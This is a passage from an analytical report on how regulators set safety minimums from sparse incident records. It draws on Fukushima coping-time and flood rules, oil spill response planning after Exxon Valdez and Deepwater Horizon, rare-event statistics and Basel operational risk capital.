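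Others blame the people who applied the method. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that engineers grossly underestimated the earthquake behind the design tsunami. They point out that the Onagawa plant survived a wave of about the same height. Blandford and May write that people had anticipated the event and disregarded it. IAEA investigators cited in the Greenpeace report found that TEPCO had not considered longer-term historical data, although international practice recommended it. Well before the accident, geophysicists had argued that magnitude 9 earthquakes could occur at any subduction zone, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another.

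The 2008 figures help to separate the two explanations. If TEPCO had added the 869 tsunami to its record and designed for the highest estimate, 9.2 meters, it could have concluded that the reactor buildings of Units 1 to 4, on ground at 10 meters, would stay dry. The 2011 wave would still have flooded them, because it was about 40 percent higher than that estimate. Even with the record extended to 869, the largest event in it was too small. A design that allowed for a great earthquake directly offshore would have come much closer to the height needed.

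The method explains the 1960s figure and probably the 2002 one, but not why the design height stayed near 6 meters after 2008, when TEPCO had its own estimate of a flood more than twice that height. The 2002 method had no rule for how strong new evidence had to be to change the figure. TEPCO asked for proof that a large earthquake had occurred off Fukushima, even though the lack of one in the record was the reason to doubt the figure.

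TEPCO had other possible ways to protect the plant besides choosing a better design height. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks*, a review of TEPCO's preparations, found enough margin against shaking but a "cliff edge" for tsunamis, where a slightly higher wave causes a far worse accident. Once water passed ground level, it entered the turbine building and reached the pumps, batteries, switchgear and generators. The council lists measures cheaper than a new seawall, such as sealing doorways, raising the generators and switchgear, or keeping spare equipment on higher ground. It cautions that these might not have been enough, but they could have given operators more time.

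Onagawa also escaped narrowly. Its main site was at 14.8 meters and the tsunami reached 13 meters, but the earthquake had lowered the coast there by more than a meter, so the real margin was probably less than 0.8 meters.

### What the accident showed about time

The main wave reached Fukushima Daiichi at about 3:37 p.m. on March 11, 51 minutes after the earthquake. It disabled nearly all electrical power, including the batteries. TEPCO reported losing emergency cooling at Units 1 and 2 within an hour of the wave, and at Unit 3 about 37 hours after it. All three reactor cores melted within 72 hours of the loss of power. Outside power did not return until March 18.

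Four other nuclear plants on the same coast faced the earthquake and tsunami that day, and they lost outside power for different times:

| Plant | Outside power after the earthquake |
|---|---|
| Higashidori | Lost for part of a day |
| Onagawa | One of five lines survived, others back the next day |
| Tokai Daini | Lost for two days |
| Fukushima Daini | One line survived |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Lost for about seven days |

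These five results come from one earthquake, so they show how long outside power can stay off when the same disaster has damaged roads, towns and transmission lines, but not how often such outages occur. Most US plants had coping times of four or eight hours under the 1988 rule, which would have been too short at several of the plants hit by the earthquake if their diesels had also failed.

How quickly help arrives is a poor measure of how long a plant must manage alone. At Fukushima Daiichi, power trucks arrived on the first night, but the explosion at Unit 1 the next afternoon damaged cables that crews had laid from them. At Fukushima Daini, workers replaced damaged motors and laid nearly 9 kilometers of temporary cable in about 36 hours while the cooling systems that still worked kept the cores covered. They could do this because one outside power line and the batteries had survived, so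 the control room still had instruments.

### The American rule and the 72 hours

In July 2011 an NRC task force recommended that every US plant be able to cope for eight hours with installed equipment and for 72 hours with additional equipment kept on site, with plans for outside help after that. The NRC adopted neither figure. Its order of March 12, 2012, required plants to cool the reactor and the spent fuel without their installed alternating-current supplies "for an indefinite period of time". In 2019 it turned the order into a general rule, section 50.155 of the reactor regulations.

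This rule, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not specify a number of hours. Owners must plan for losing all alternating-current power together with normal access to the body of water that absorbs the reactor's heat. They must also arrange for outside resources that can continue the cooling until the plant's own systems are adequate again. In practice, a plant relies first on its batteries and steam-driven pumps, then on portable pumps and generators stored on site, and later on equipment from outside. The industry keeps shared equipment in Memphis and Phoenix and plans to deliver it to any US plant within 24 hours.

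The accident supports several parts of this requirement. The strategies must work across the whole site at once, and at Daiichi three reactors lost cooling together. The order on monitoring water levels in spent fuel pools responds to a concern during the accident, when operators could not see how much water remained above the stored fuel. The need for equipment that can work without the plant's own switchgear also follows from the flooding.

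The 72-hour figure is mostly a convention. Before the accident, designers of passive reactors, which cool themselves without pumps, already used three days as the time a plant should survive without operator action. The figure therefore did not come from the steam-driven pump at Unit 2, which ran for about 70 hours after the tsunami. Three days would have covered the outage at Tokai Daini and less than half of the one at Fukushima Daiichi. The figure also doesn't help with the early hours. At Unit 1, a portable pump would have had to start almost at once, so the time needed to connect it matters as much as how long it can run.

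The rule keeps one weakness of the method, because it requires owners to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those assumed in the plant's design basis. If Fukushima Daiichi had kept portable pumps protected only to 6.1 meters, the tsunami could have destroyed them too. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted protection against the hazards that owners recalculated after 2011, but the Commission removed that requirement before it issued the final rule in 2019. The final rule's major provisions also leave out a requirement for an integrated response capability, which the Commission had proposed in 2015.

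The agency did not repeat the comparison of costs and doses it had used in 1988 to choose between four and eight hours. Its cost estimate for the 2019 rule, about $110,000 per site, covers only the work of checking existing programs against the new text. Plants had already bought the equipment under the 2012 order, so the estimate does not show whether requiring "indefinitely" was worth more than requiring 72 hours.

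### Seven days and stored water in Japan

Since July 2013, Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, has required each plant to be able to manage a severe accident with its own equipment and supplies for seven days, and to arrange for outside support to be available by the sixth day. This fits the week that Fukushima Daiichi spent without outside power. However, US plants already usually kept seven days of diesel fuel for their emergency generators, so the accident may have confirmed a customary figure instead of producing a new one. The length of one outage also does not establish a maximum for future ones.

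Once the number of days is fixed, decay heat determines the water. The table continues the earlier calculation for a reactor of 2,700 megawatts, with rough averages for the decay heat over the longer periods:

| Time without other cooling | Average decay heat (percent of full power) | Water boiled off (gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 51,000 |
| 8 hours | 1.1 | 87,000 |
| 72 hours | 0.6 | 430,000 |
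| 7 days | 0.45 | 750,000 |

Extending the period from eight hours to seven days makes it 21 times as long but requires less than nine times as much water. A seven-day supply is still more than twice the 300,000-gallon minimum in the NRC's fire guidance, and a site with several reactors needs one for each.

On March 12, 2011, crews at Fukushima Daiichi used fire engines to inject about 80 metric tons (21,000 gallons) of fresh water into Unit 1, then switched to seawater that evening because nearby fresh water had run out. By then the core had already melted. At that stage the decay heat of Unit 1 could boil off roughly 3,300 gallons an hour, so the supply would have lasted a little over six hours even if all of it had reached the core. The accident is good evidence that plants need a large store of fresh water that fire engines can reach, but it does not show how large that store should be.

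After the accident, TEPCO built a reservoir of about 20,000 metric tons (5.3 million gallons) on high ground at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which has seven reactors. The reservoir would supply seven reactors of 2,700 megawatts for a week, or the larger ones at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa for about five days if all seven had been running. Seawater is an unlimited backup, as it was in 2011, but its salt damages equipment and can build up in a core as the water boils away. The reservoir gives operators time before they have to use seawater.

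### Whether the US has relaxed its requirements

The wording of section 50.155 had not changed as of July 10, 2026. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would relax the analysis of events beyond the design basis, except those that a regulation already addresses, such as station blackout. The agency does not list section 50.155 among its examples, but the same reasoning should apply to it. The new definitions would apply to new applications, and existing plants could choose to adopt them.

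The NRC has already completed other parts of its overhaul. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* describes a final rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) covers another rule, published on November 3, 2026, that sets faster procedures for licensing hearings. Neither rule concerns how long a plant must keep its reactor cool. In December 2025 the NRC also proposed expiry dates for several rules that it considers obsolete. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) singles out the rule on aircraft impact assessments.

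A change to flood design could indirectly weaken the protection of portable pumps and generators. The NRC has drafted a new version of its flooding guide in which equipment must withstand rarer floods if its failure would have worse consequences, so less important equipment could have a lower design flood. Because section 50.155 ties the protection of the portable pumps and generators to the design basis, a new plant with a lower design flood could store them closer to the water without any change to the rule.

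## Oil spill response capacity, set by size of spill

US rules require the owner of an oil tanker to plan for spills of three sizes, each with its own minimum for equipment and arrival times, whereas the engineers at Fukushima Daiichi chose one design tsunami for the whole site. Because small spills are frequent and large ones rare, the rules require a modest amount of equipment within an hour or two and much more over the next few days. The same structure could suit any technology with that pattern of incidents, possibly including AI.

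The rules followed the Exxon Valdez accident of March 1989, when the tanker ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 257,000 barrels of crude oil (a barrel is 42 gallons). The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which requires owners of tankers and oil terminals to arrange in advance for enough private equipment to remove a worst-case spill "to the maximum extent practicable". The act left regulators to set most of the numbers. In early 1992 a committee of 26 outside organizations and the Coast Guard negotiated recommendations, and the final rule for ships followed in January 1996.

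### The three sizes

The Coast Guard calls the three sizes the average most probable, maximum most probable and worst-case discharge. The volumes come from *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the federal regulations. The arrival times are for higher volume port areas, the regulatory term for busy ports.

| Discharge | Volume for a tanker | Equipment required |
|---|---|---|
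| Average most probable | 50 barrels or 1 percent of the cargo, whichever is less, spilled while loading or unloading | Floating barriers (boom) twice the ship's length within 1 hour, and skimmers for 50 barrels a day within 2 hours |
| Maximum most probable | 2,500 barrels, or 10 percent of capacity for ships that hold less than 25,000 | Skimmers that can recover half the volume per day, within 12 hours |
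| Worst case | The entire cargo, in adverse weather | Skimmers in three waves, within 12, 36 and 60 hours |

Skimmers lift oil off the water. In most other waters the Coast Guard allows 24 hours for the middle class of spill and 24, 48 and 72 hours for the worst case.

Only the two smaller classes draw on spill records. The Coast Guard based the 50-barrel figure on five years of national data and on trends in smaller spills (*Vessel Response Plans*, 1996). It rejected a commenter's request for 25 barrels on the Great Lakes because the commenter had not supplied substantial data, but its reply does not give the share of spills smaller than 50 barrels. The Coast Guard added the 1 percent limit for small cargoes to match its rule for terminals.

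The 2,500-barrel figure has a clearer origin. The Coast Guard analyzed tanker and barge spills from 1985 through 1989 and found that about 99 percent were 2,500 barrels or smaller. Those spills accounted for a much smaller share of the oil. The Exxon Valdez spill, which happened in that period, released as much oil as a hundred spills of 2,500 barrels.

Another commenter objected that the largest spill on the Great Lakes in ten years had been only 500 barrels. The Coast Guard answered that defining the class separately for each location was not feasible. It did not argue that ten years without a larger spill is weak evidence that one won't happen. The agency does set different requirements by region for dispersants, the chemicals that break up a slick. Tankers on the Gulf Coast need twice as much dispersant capacity in the first 12 hours as tankers elsewhere, because large spills are more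 likely there.

The worst case does not depend on spill data. Congress defined it in the statute as the loss of everything on board.

### One tanker, from cargo to skimmers

The eCFR works through a tanker that carries 100,000 barrels of heavy fuel oil from a busy port to another area. Its worst-case discharge is 100,000 barrels. The owner must plan to recover half of this on the water near shore, or 50,000 barrels. Spilled oil absorbs water and swells, by an assumed factor of 1.4 for this type of oil, so the planning volume is 70,000 barrels. (The owner must also hire a contractor able to clean 98,000 barrels off the shore. The two volumes overlap because nobody can know in advance how much oil will land.)

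The required daily capacity is a fixed fraction of the 70,000 barrels, which rises with each wave of equipment:

| Hours after discovery | Fraction | Required capacity (barrels per day) | Skimmers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.15 | 10,500 | 6 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 17,500 | 10 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 28,000 | 16 |

These are running totals, so the 16 skimmers include the first ten. If everything arrived on time and ran at the required rate, the fleet would collect 10,500 barrels on its first day, 17,500 on the second and 28,000 a day after that, reaching 70,000 barrels 96 hours after discovery. The calculation does not account for the remaining oil being spread more thinly and harder to collect by then.

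The number of skimmers depends on how much the Coast Guard reduces, or derates, the manufacturer's capacity. The skimmer in the example can pump 267 gallons a minute, which is 381 barrels an hour or about 9,140 barrels a day. The owner may count only 20 percent of that, or 1,829 barrels a day, which the skimmer could pump in just under five hours at full speed. The reduction allows for darkness, weather, waves and water mixed into the oil, but the regulation cites no measurements from spills to support 20 percent.

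An owner can replace this factor with test results. In the example, a standard test shows that the skimmer recovers 314 barrels of oil an hour, and the owner has enough crew and equipment to run it for 12 hours a day. The credit rises to 3,768 barrels a day, so three skimmers are enough for the first wave instead of six. The owner also needs temporary storage for twice the daily recovery capacity, here 21,000 barrels for the first wave, because skimmers pick up a lot of water. An owner with less storage must reduce the claimed recovery capacity to match.

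### Caps on the worst case

In most coastal waters, the Coast Guard caps the capacity that owners of large tankers must contract for at 12,500 barrels a day for the first wave, 25,000 for the second and 50,000 for the third, even if this calculation gives a higher figure. It describes the caps as the practical and technical limits of what one owner can arrange in advance.

The caps don't affect the 100,000-barrel tanker. The example printed in the regulation limits the first wave to 10,000 barrels a day, but that was the cap in 1993. The caps rose by 25 percent in 1998, and the example still uses the old one.

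For heavy fuel oil near shore, the caps limit all three waves once the cargo exceeds about 180,000 barrels. The formula would require 105,000 barrels a day of capacity in the first wave for a tanker carrying a million barrels, but the owner has to contract for only 12,500, the same as for a ship one-fifth the size. The owner must also name sources of additional equipment, up to twice the cap, but does not need a contract for it. MarineLink, a shipping trade publication, notes that the caps do not relieve owners of their legal duty to plan for and clean up a worst-case spill. For the largest ships, however, the equipment guaranteed in advance is based on what the industry could supply in the 1990s and hardly varies with the size of the spill.

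The rules are stricter in Prince William Sound, where the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Tankers that load at the Alaska pipeline's terminal must have skimmers that can recover 30,000 barrels a day and arrive within six hours. This is more than twice the ordinary cap on capacity and half the ordinary arrival time. Their owners must also arrange for enough trained people to remove at least 200,000 barrels to the extent practicable, somewhat less than the Exxon Valdez spilled.

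### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well about a mile below the surface. The Minerals Management Service regulated BP's response plan under its offshore drilling rules, which were separate from the Coast Guard's tanker rules but also compared daily recovery capacity with a worst case. According to Courthouse News, the agency had approved the plan in July 2009. In it, BP put the worst case at 250,000 barrels a day and claimed that its equipment could recover 491,721 barrels a day, or 197 percent of that amount, even in bad weather.

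BP's planned worst case was large enough, at about four times the actual flow of the Deepwater Horizon spill. *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A*, from BOEM, the federal agency that leases offshore areas, gives that flow as 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day. At Fukushima, by contrast, the design tsunami was less than half the height of the real one.

Even so, PBS, citing the Washington Post, reported in early July that skimming had averaged less than 900 barrels a day, under 0.2 percent of the claimed capacity. Skimmers had collected 67,143 barrels in total, while crews had burned 238,095 and captured about 632,410 directly at the well. The report put the total release at about 2 million barrels, but later flow estimates imply at least 4 million by that date, which means skimmers had recovered less than 2 percent of the oil.

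BP's claimed capacity of 491,721 barrels a day already included a reduction for darkness and weather, but it was still unrealistic. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) found signs that nobody had checked it. Another scenario in the same plan gave the capacity as 339,207 barrels a day, and the plan listed less than 300,000 barrels of storage. Under the Coast Guard's tanker rule, that much storage would have limited BP to claiming 150,000 barrels a day. That was still more than twice the real flow, so a storage check alone would not have exposed the problem. An Associated Press analysis, HeraldNet's *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, also found that the plan named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005 and listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive species.

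The calculation has a more basic flaw because it uses how fast a skimmer can pump and ignores how much oil reaches the skimmer. A skimmer with a 30-meter opening, moving at one knot through oil a tenth of a millimeter thick, can collect at most about 35 barrels an hour, or 350 in ten hours of daylight, however powerful its pump is. If the oil is one millimeter thick, the limit is ten times higher. A tanker accident can leave a thick slick near the ship for the first hours, but the oil from Macondo rose through a mile of water and spread out before skimmers could reach it.

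The Washington Post also blamed slow response, inadequate equipment, untrained crews and bad weather. It is not possible to tell from the recovery figures how much of the shortfall came from these causes and how much from the flaw in the calculation, and the average of 900 barrels includes the early weeks when equipment was still arriving. The rules also did not guarantee performance. In the related rules for ships that carry oil only as fuel, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Coast Guard describes the equipment and arrival times as planning criteria based on assumptions that "may not exist during an actual oil spill incident". These caveats could explain a shortfall of half or even 90 percent, but the shortfall here was more than 99 percent.

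Response capacity has a better record for smaller spills. The Coast Guard's report on the accident stated that the system set up by the 1990 act had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. Crews constantly test the equipment for small spills, but the worst-case capacity for an offshore well had never been tested by a spill of this size.

### The time to stop the flow

A tanker can spill no more than its cargo, but the total from a blown-out well is the daily flow multiplied by the number of days it takes to stop it. BP's plan included a figure for how much oil it could recover each day. However, according to the national commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon accident, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months. Within a week of the explosion, the company began adapting shallow-water equipment and designing new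 devices.

BP capped the well on July 15, after 87 days, and used a relief well to plug it permanently in September. At the estimated flow, the well released about as much oil each day as skimmers collected in two months. If the flow was constant, capping the well after 14 days would have prevented about 84 percent of the release. No realistic increase in skimming could have achieved as much, but the regulator had set a minimum for recovery without limiting the time to cap a well.

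The Coast Guard had already written such times into other rules. Tankers carrying oil heavier than water must have access to portable pumps that can empty the largest cargo tank in 24 hours, and near shore the pumps must be able to arrive within 12 hours. For oil terminals, CustomsMobile's *Worst case discharge* gives a formula that includes the time to discover a leak and the time to shut off the flow, based on past discharges or the best estimate. If a pipe carries 1,000 barrels an hour and the owner needs 15 minutes to notice a break and 15 to close the valves, the worst case includes 500 barrels from the flow alone. Faster detection reduces both the spill and the equipment the owner needs. BP's plan gave its worst case as a volume per day, so a faster way to stop the well would not have changed the figure.

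### What changed afterward

Crews stopped the flow with a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that is lowered onto the well and then closed. Oil companies have since built several and keep them ready in the Gulf through shared organizations, such as the Marine Well Containment Company. In 2016 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), one of the successors to the Minerals Management Service, required deepwater operators to have access to capping stacks and the means to deploy them. A separate rule that year, for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, required that a capping stack be able to reach the well within 24 hours of a loss of control.

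BSEE also reconsidered how to measure skimming. *How Much is Enough*, a BSEE paper by Caplis, explains that agencies developed the derated daily capacity after the Exxon Valdez spill and compared it with the worst-case volume in each plan, and that Deepwater Horizon drew attention to the weakness of this approach. BSEE has since developed a calculator that starts from the skimmer's speed, the width of its opening and the thickness of the oil, as in the example above. BSEE's *Oil Spill Response Equipment Capabilities Analysis* (2017) also considers dispersants, burning and the time equipment takes to arrive.

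The tanker rules have changed much less. As of August 2026, the Coast Guard still credits an untested skimmer with 20 percent of its pumping capacity, and the caps for most coastal waters are the same as in 1998. The regulation requires the agency to keep reviewing whether higher caps are practicable and would help recover more oil.

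## How many incidents justify a number

A commenter on the Coast Guard's tanker rules wanted a smaller planning volume for the Great Lakes because no spill there had exceeded 500 barrels in ten years. If larger spills averaged three per decade, about 5 percent of decades would still pass without one. At 95 percent confidence, ten years without a larger spill therefore rules out only average rates above three per decade, which is weak support for a smaller volume.

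How large a record a regulator needs depends on the claim. Estimating how often an event happens requires exposure data, while estimating the share of events that a minimum covers requires measurements from separate incidents. More incidents help much less with a claim about an event far larger than any on record.

### How often an event happens

If incidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the number in an exposure *E* follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−λ*E*). That chance falls to 5 percent when λ*E* is about 3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* years or trials with no events. For the Great Lakes, ten years without a spill gives an upper bound of about 0.3 spills a year.

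To show that an event happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a regulator needs 3/0.0001, or 30,000 reactor-years without one. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 300 years to supply them. Any event that does occur raises the requirement. In this table, the middle column gives the range of expected numbers consistent with the count, with a 5 percent chance of error at each end:

| Events in the record | Expected number | Reactor-years needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
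|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.05–4.7 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 2.0–10.5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 5.4–17.0 | 170,000 |
| 100 | 84–118 | 1,180,000 |

Ten events are enough to estimate a rate to within a factor of two, and a hundred to within about 20 percent. The NRC's 32 fires in 250 reactor-years imply an expected count between 23 and 43, or one fire every 6 to 11 reactor-years, so the staff's rounding to one in ten reactor-years was reasonable. But only one of those fires, at Browns Ferry, came close to uncovering a core. A single event in 250 reactor-years is consistent with a rate between one in 53 and one in 4,900 reactor-years.

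The same arithmetic applies to the frequency thresholds in the NRC's July 2026 proposal. Showing by counting alone that an event's frequency is below the lower threshold, 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, would take 3 million reactor-years without the event. Analysts therefore multiply the frequencies of more common failures, which requires much less data. The NRC staff did this for station blackout.

For equipment that must start on demand, each attempted start is a trial. A plant can use 59 successful starts in a row to show that a diesel generator fails to start no more than 5 percent of the time, and 119 to show that it fails no more than 2.5 percent of the time.

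### What share of events a minimum covers

Many design minimums imply a claim about coverage, for example that two hours of water is enough for nearly every fire. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a way to test such claims without knowing the shape of the distribution. Suppose a regulator sets the minimum at the largest demand in *n* independent records. The chance that all *n* fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1 percent for 58 records and 4.8 percent for 59. With 59 records, the regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the largest exceeds the 95th percentile. Engineers use the same number to decide how many times to simulate a reactor accident. They can make the runs independent by drawing the inputs at random, but regulators cannot make records of real accidents independent in this way.

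To be 95% confident that a minimum covers the 95th percentile, a regulator who discards the largest record as an outlier and uses the second largest needs 93 records. Using the third largest takes 124. If the regulator uses the largest record, the same confidence takes 29 records for the 90th percentile and 299 for the 99th.

In the invented example of ten plant fires, a minimum set at the duration of the longest fire, 150 minutes, covers at least 74 percent of future fires at 95 percent confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A minimum of one hour, the second longest duration, covers at least 61 percent. Ten fires are therefore too few to show that one hour covers 90 percent of fires. The six storms behind the station blackout rule are also too few, since a minimum set at the longest outage, 8.9 hours, covers at least about 61 percent of such storms at the same confidence.

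If all events come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding the largest of *n* earlier ones. Browns Ferry is a single record, so the next comparable fire has an even chance of needing more than its half hour of hose work. The protection beyond that comes from the staff's factor of four. One accident can still show that a demand is possible, which is sometimes enough to justify a rule.

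The interval around the 99 of 106 aircraft accidents in which crews used less water than the expert panel recommended comes from a standard formula for proportions:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 99/106, or 0.934, *n* is 106, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is 0.919 ± 0.049, or 87 to 97 percent. To claim 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, the panel would have needed at most one of the 106 accidents to exceed its quantities. Seven did, and the panel would have needed about 260 records, with only those seven exceeding its quantities, to make the same claim.

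### Events rarer than the record

To estimate how large an event beyond the record might be, which Wilks's method does not do, engineers fit a curve to the recorded events and extend it. Suppose measurements put a river's 10-year flood at 1,000 cubic meters per second and its 100-year flood at 2,000. For each tenfold increase in the return period, one curve through these points adds 1,000 cubic meters per second, and another doubles the flow. Between 10 and 100 years, the curves differ by at most about 6 percent, too little for a few decades of data to distinguish them. At 10,000 years, the first gives 4,000 and the second 8,000.

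Estimates from real methods differ in the same way. A table in Water Power Magazine compares three estimates of the return periods of historic English floods. For a 2007 flood on the Rother, the estimates are 56, 65 and 80 years. For a 1920 flood on the Lud, they are 19,000, 33,000 and 675,000 years.

Hydrologists can lengthen the record by pooling data from similar rivers. Robson and Reed, in *Statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation*, the third volume of Britain's Flood Estimation Handbook, advise using about five station-years for each year of the return period, where a station-year is one year of data from one gauge. Estimating the 100-year flood then takes 500 station-years, such as 13 gauges with about 40 years each. That group should contain about five floods of the target size, which leaves their frequency uncertain by a factor of more than two in either direction. Estimating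 the 10,000-year flood would take 50,000 station-years, or 1,250 such gauges.

The Environment Agency's *Improving the FEH statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation* later recommended changes to the Handbook's procedures, and hydrologists now commonly pool about 500 station-years whatever the return period. Under the older rule, 500 station-years support estimates only up to the 100-year flood, and longer records raise that limit slowly. The gauges used in the Handbook's 2025 update typically have 19 more years of data, according to UKCEH (2025), the research center that maintains the method. For a pool of 13 gauges, this adds 247 station-years, which extends the return period by about 50 years.

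The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, sets limits on how far an estimate can credibly go beyond the data. The limits in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* depend on the kind of evidence. These are the rarest floods it considers credible to estimate under the best conditions:

| Evidence | Yearly exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| One river gauge | 1 in 200 |
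| Gauges across a region | 1 in 1,000 |
| One gauge and traces of ancient floods at the site | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gauges and traces of ancient floods across a region | 1 in 40,000 |
| Several regional data sets combined | 1 in 100,000 |

Traces of ancient floods, like the sand from the 869 tsunami in Japan, extend the limit more than extra gauges do because the traces cover thousands of years. The Bureau of Reclamation nevertheless plots its flood curves down to a probability of one in 100 million, a thousand times lower than the most generous limit in the table. The USGS's *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020) warns of large uncertainties when hydrologists use one site's gauge record to estimate floods rarer than one in 1,000.

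An NRC document on Reclamation's methods puts the current consensus limit for reliable flood estimates at one in 10,000 per year. The NRC's 2026 proposal would end the design basis at the same frequency, so regulators would be comparing floods with the threshold just where the estimates stop being reliable. Plants on rivers have usually been designed for the probable maximum flood instead. The summary of Reclamation's principles in *Flood Hazards* advises against assigning that flood a probability, so designing for it cannot show whether a plant meets the threshold.

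### When the next accident may dwarf the last

A curve's error beyond the recorded incidents depends on its tail, the part that describes rare, large events. A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event exceeds a size *x* is (*u*/*x*)^α for any *x* above a threshold *u*. Events that exceed a size ten times as large are a hundred times as rare when α = 2, but only about 3.5 times as rare when α = 0.55.

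In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) estimated a tail exponent of 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents, using the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million. Their full dataset contains 174 events from 1946 through 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. They expressed the harm in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Fukushima accounts for about 60 percent of the total cost.

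For a Pareto distribution, the chance that a record-breaking event is at least *r* times as large as the old record is *r*^−α. With α = 0.55, the next accident to cost more than Fukushima has an even chance of costing at least 3.5 times as much, and a 28 percent chance of costing at least ten times as much. A limit set 50 percent above the worst past event would cover only one record-breaking accident in five.

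When α is below 1, the average cost is mathematically infinite, so the observed average tends to keep rising as the record grows. In practice, something limits the damage. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima. By their formula, raising that maximum tenfold nearly triples the average. The data are insufficient to determine which maximum is right.

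They estimate an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Some of that uncertainty comes from the small number of accidents. The standard error of the Pareto exponent α is roughly α/√*n*, or 0.07 for 59 accidents, so values from about 0.41 to 0.69 are plausible. Fukushima cost about $166 billion, and accidents costing more than $20 million happen about once a year. A single Pareto curve with α = 0.55 then gives one accident at least as costly as Fukushima about every 140 years, but the plausible values of α give intervals from about 40 to 500 years.

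The choice of model adds more uncertainty. Wheatley and colleagues prefer a heavier tail for the largest accidents, which they call "dragon kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest. Their evidence is that four radiation releases (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) cluster well above the others, but the test used only 15 releases, including those four. For damage in dollars, they had too few accidents to characterize a separate regime. Their estimate of the damage in the worst year out of a hundred ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the tail and the accident rate.

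The paper also answers objections to this kind of analysis. Specialists in probabilistic safety analysis, which calculates accident frequencies from possible failures, say that their method is sound and that its results differ from the record because most studies leave out external events. Some nuclear experts argue that no two reactors are alike and that the industry fixes each vulnerability an accident exposes, so past accidents are of little use in predicting the next. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers also deal with companies that learn from their losses, and still find stable patterns. The reply is only partly convincing, because insurers usually have far more than 59 losses to study. But learning does not explain away the heavy tail, which appeared after the changes that followed Three Mile Island.

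Accident costs can have a heavy tail even when the quantity a rule regulates does not. The cost of a nuclear accident depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, but the water needed to cool a core depends mainly on decay heat. If a quantity has a physical limit, such as the oil in a tanker, regulators can use that limit instead of estimating the tail. Without such a limit, a minimum set to match the worst event so far could be far too small.

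### A standard that asked too much of the data

Bank regulators tried to base a minimum on the far end of a heavy-tailed distribution when they required capital against operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits, system failures and processing errors. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, let banks calculate this capital with their own models. Its *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a late edition of the rules, required an estimate comparable to the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses, which a bank should exceed in one year out of 1,000. Banks needed only five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the method.

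By Wilks's formula, a bank would need 2,995 yearly loss totals to be 95 percent confident that the largest exceeds the 99.9th percentile. Banks could work with fewer years of data because they modeled individual losses, of which they had many. Suppose a bank records 100 losses a year above €10,000 and fits a Pareto distribution with α = 1. With a tail that heavy, one huge loss usually accounts for most of an extreme year, so the bank can approximate the 99.9th percentile of its yearly total by estimating the size of a loss exceeded once in 1,000 years, or once in 100,000 losses. The fitted distribution puts that loss at €1 billion. But if the bank has only 500 losses on record, α could plausibly lie between 0.91 and 1.09, which gives estimates from €3.1 billion down to €390 million.

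The rules stated that estimates from loss data could be "unreliable" for business lines with heavy-tailed loss distributions and few losses. Banks could then give more weight to expert scenarios and to information about their controls. They also had to use data from other banks, including the scale of those banks' business and the causes of their losses. The most extreme part of the requirement therefore depended heavily on judgment, and banks could reasonably arrive at different numbers.

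In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to drop the models. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites their complexity and the wide range of modeling practices, which made banks' capital hard to compare. It does not mention a shortage of data, although a shortage would help explain why the models diverged. The final version followed in December 2017, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of banks. It bases capital on a bank's income and expenses and, in some countries, its past losses. Under the Basel Committee text, banks without five years of high-quality loss data must generally leave their losses out of the calculation.

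US regulators proposed the same step on March 19, 2026, and took comments until June 18, according to the FDIC's *Comments RIN 3064–AF29* (2026). Here, limited data was part of the stated reason. *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, reports that the agencies attributed differences in capital between banks with similar risks to modeling difficulties, limited data and the subjectivity of estimating extreme losses.

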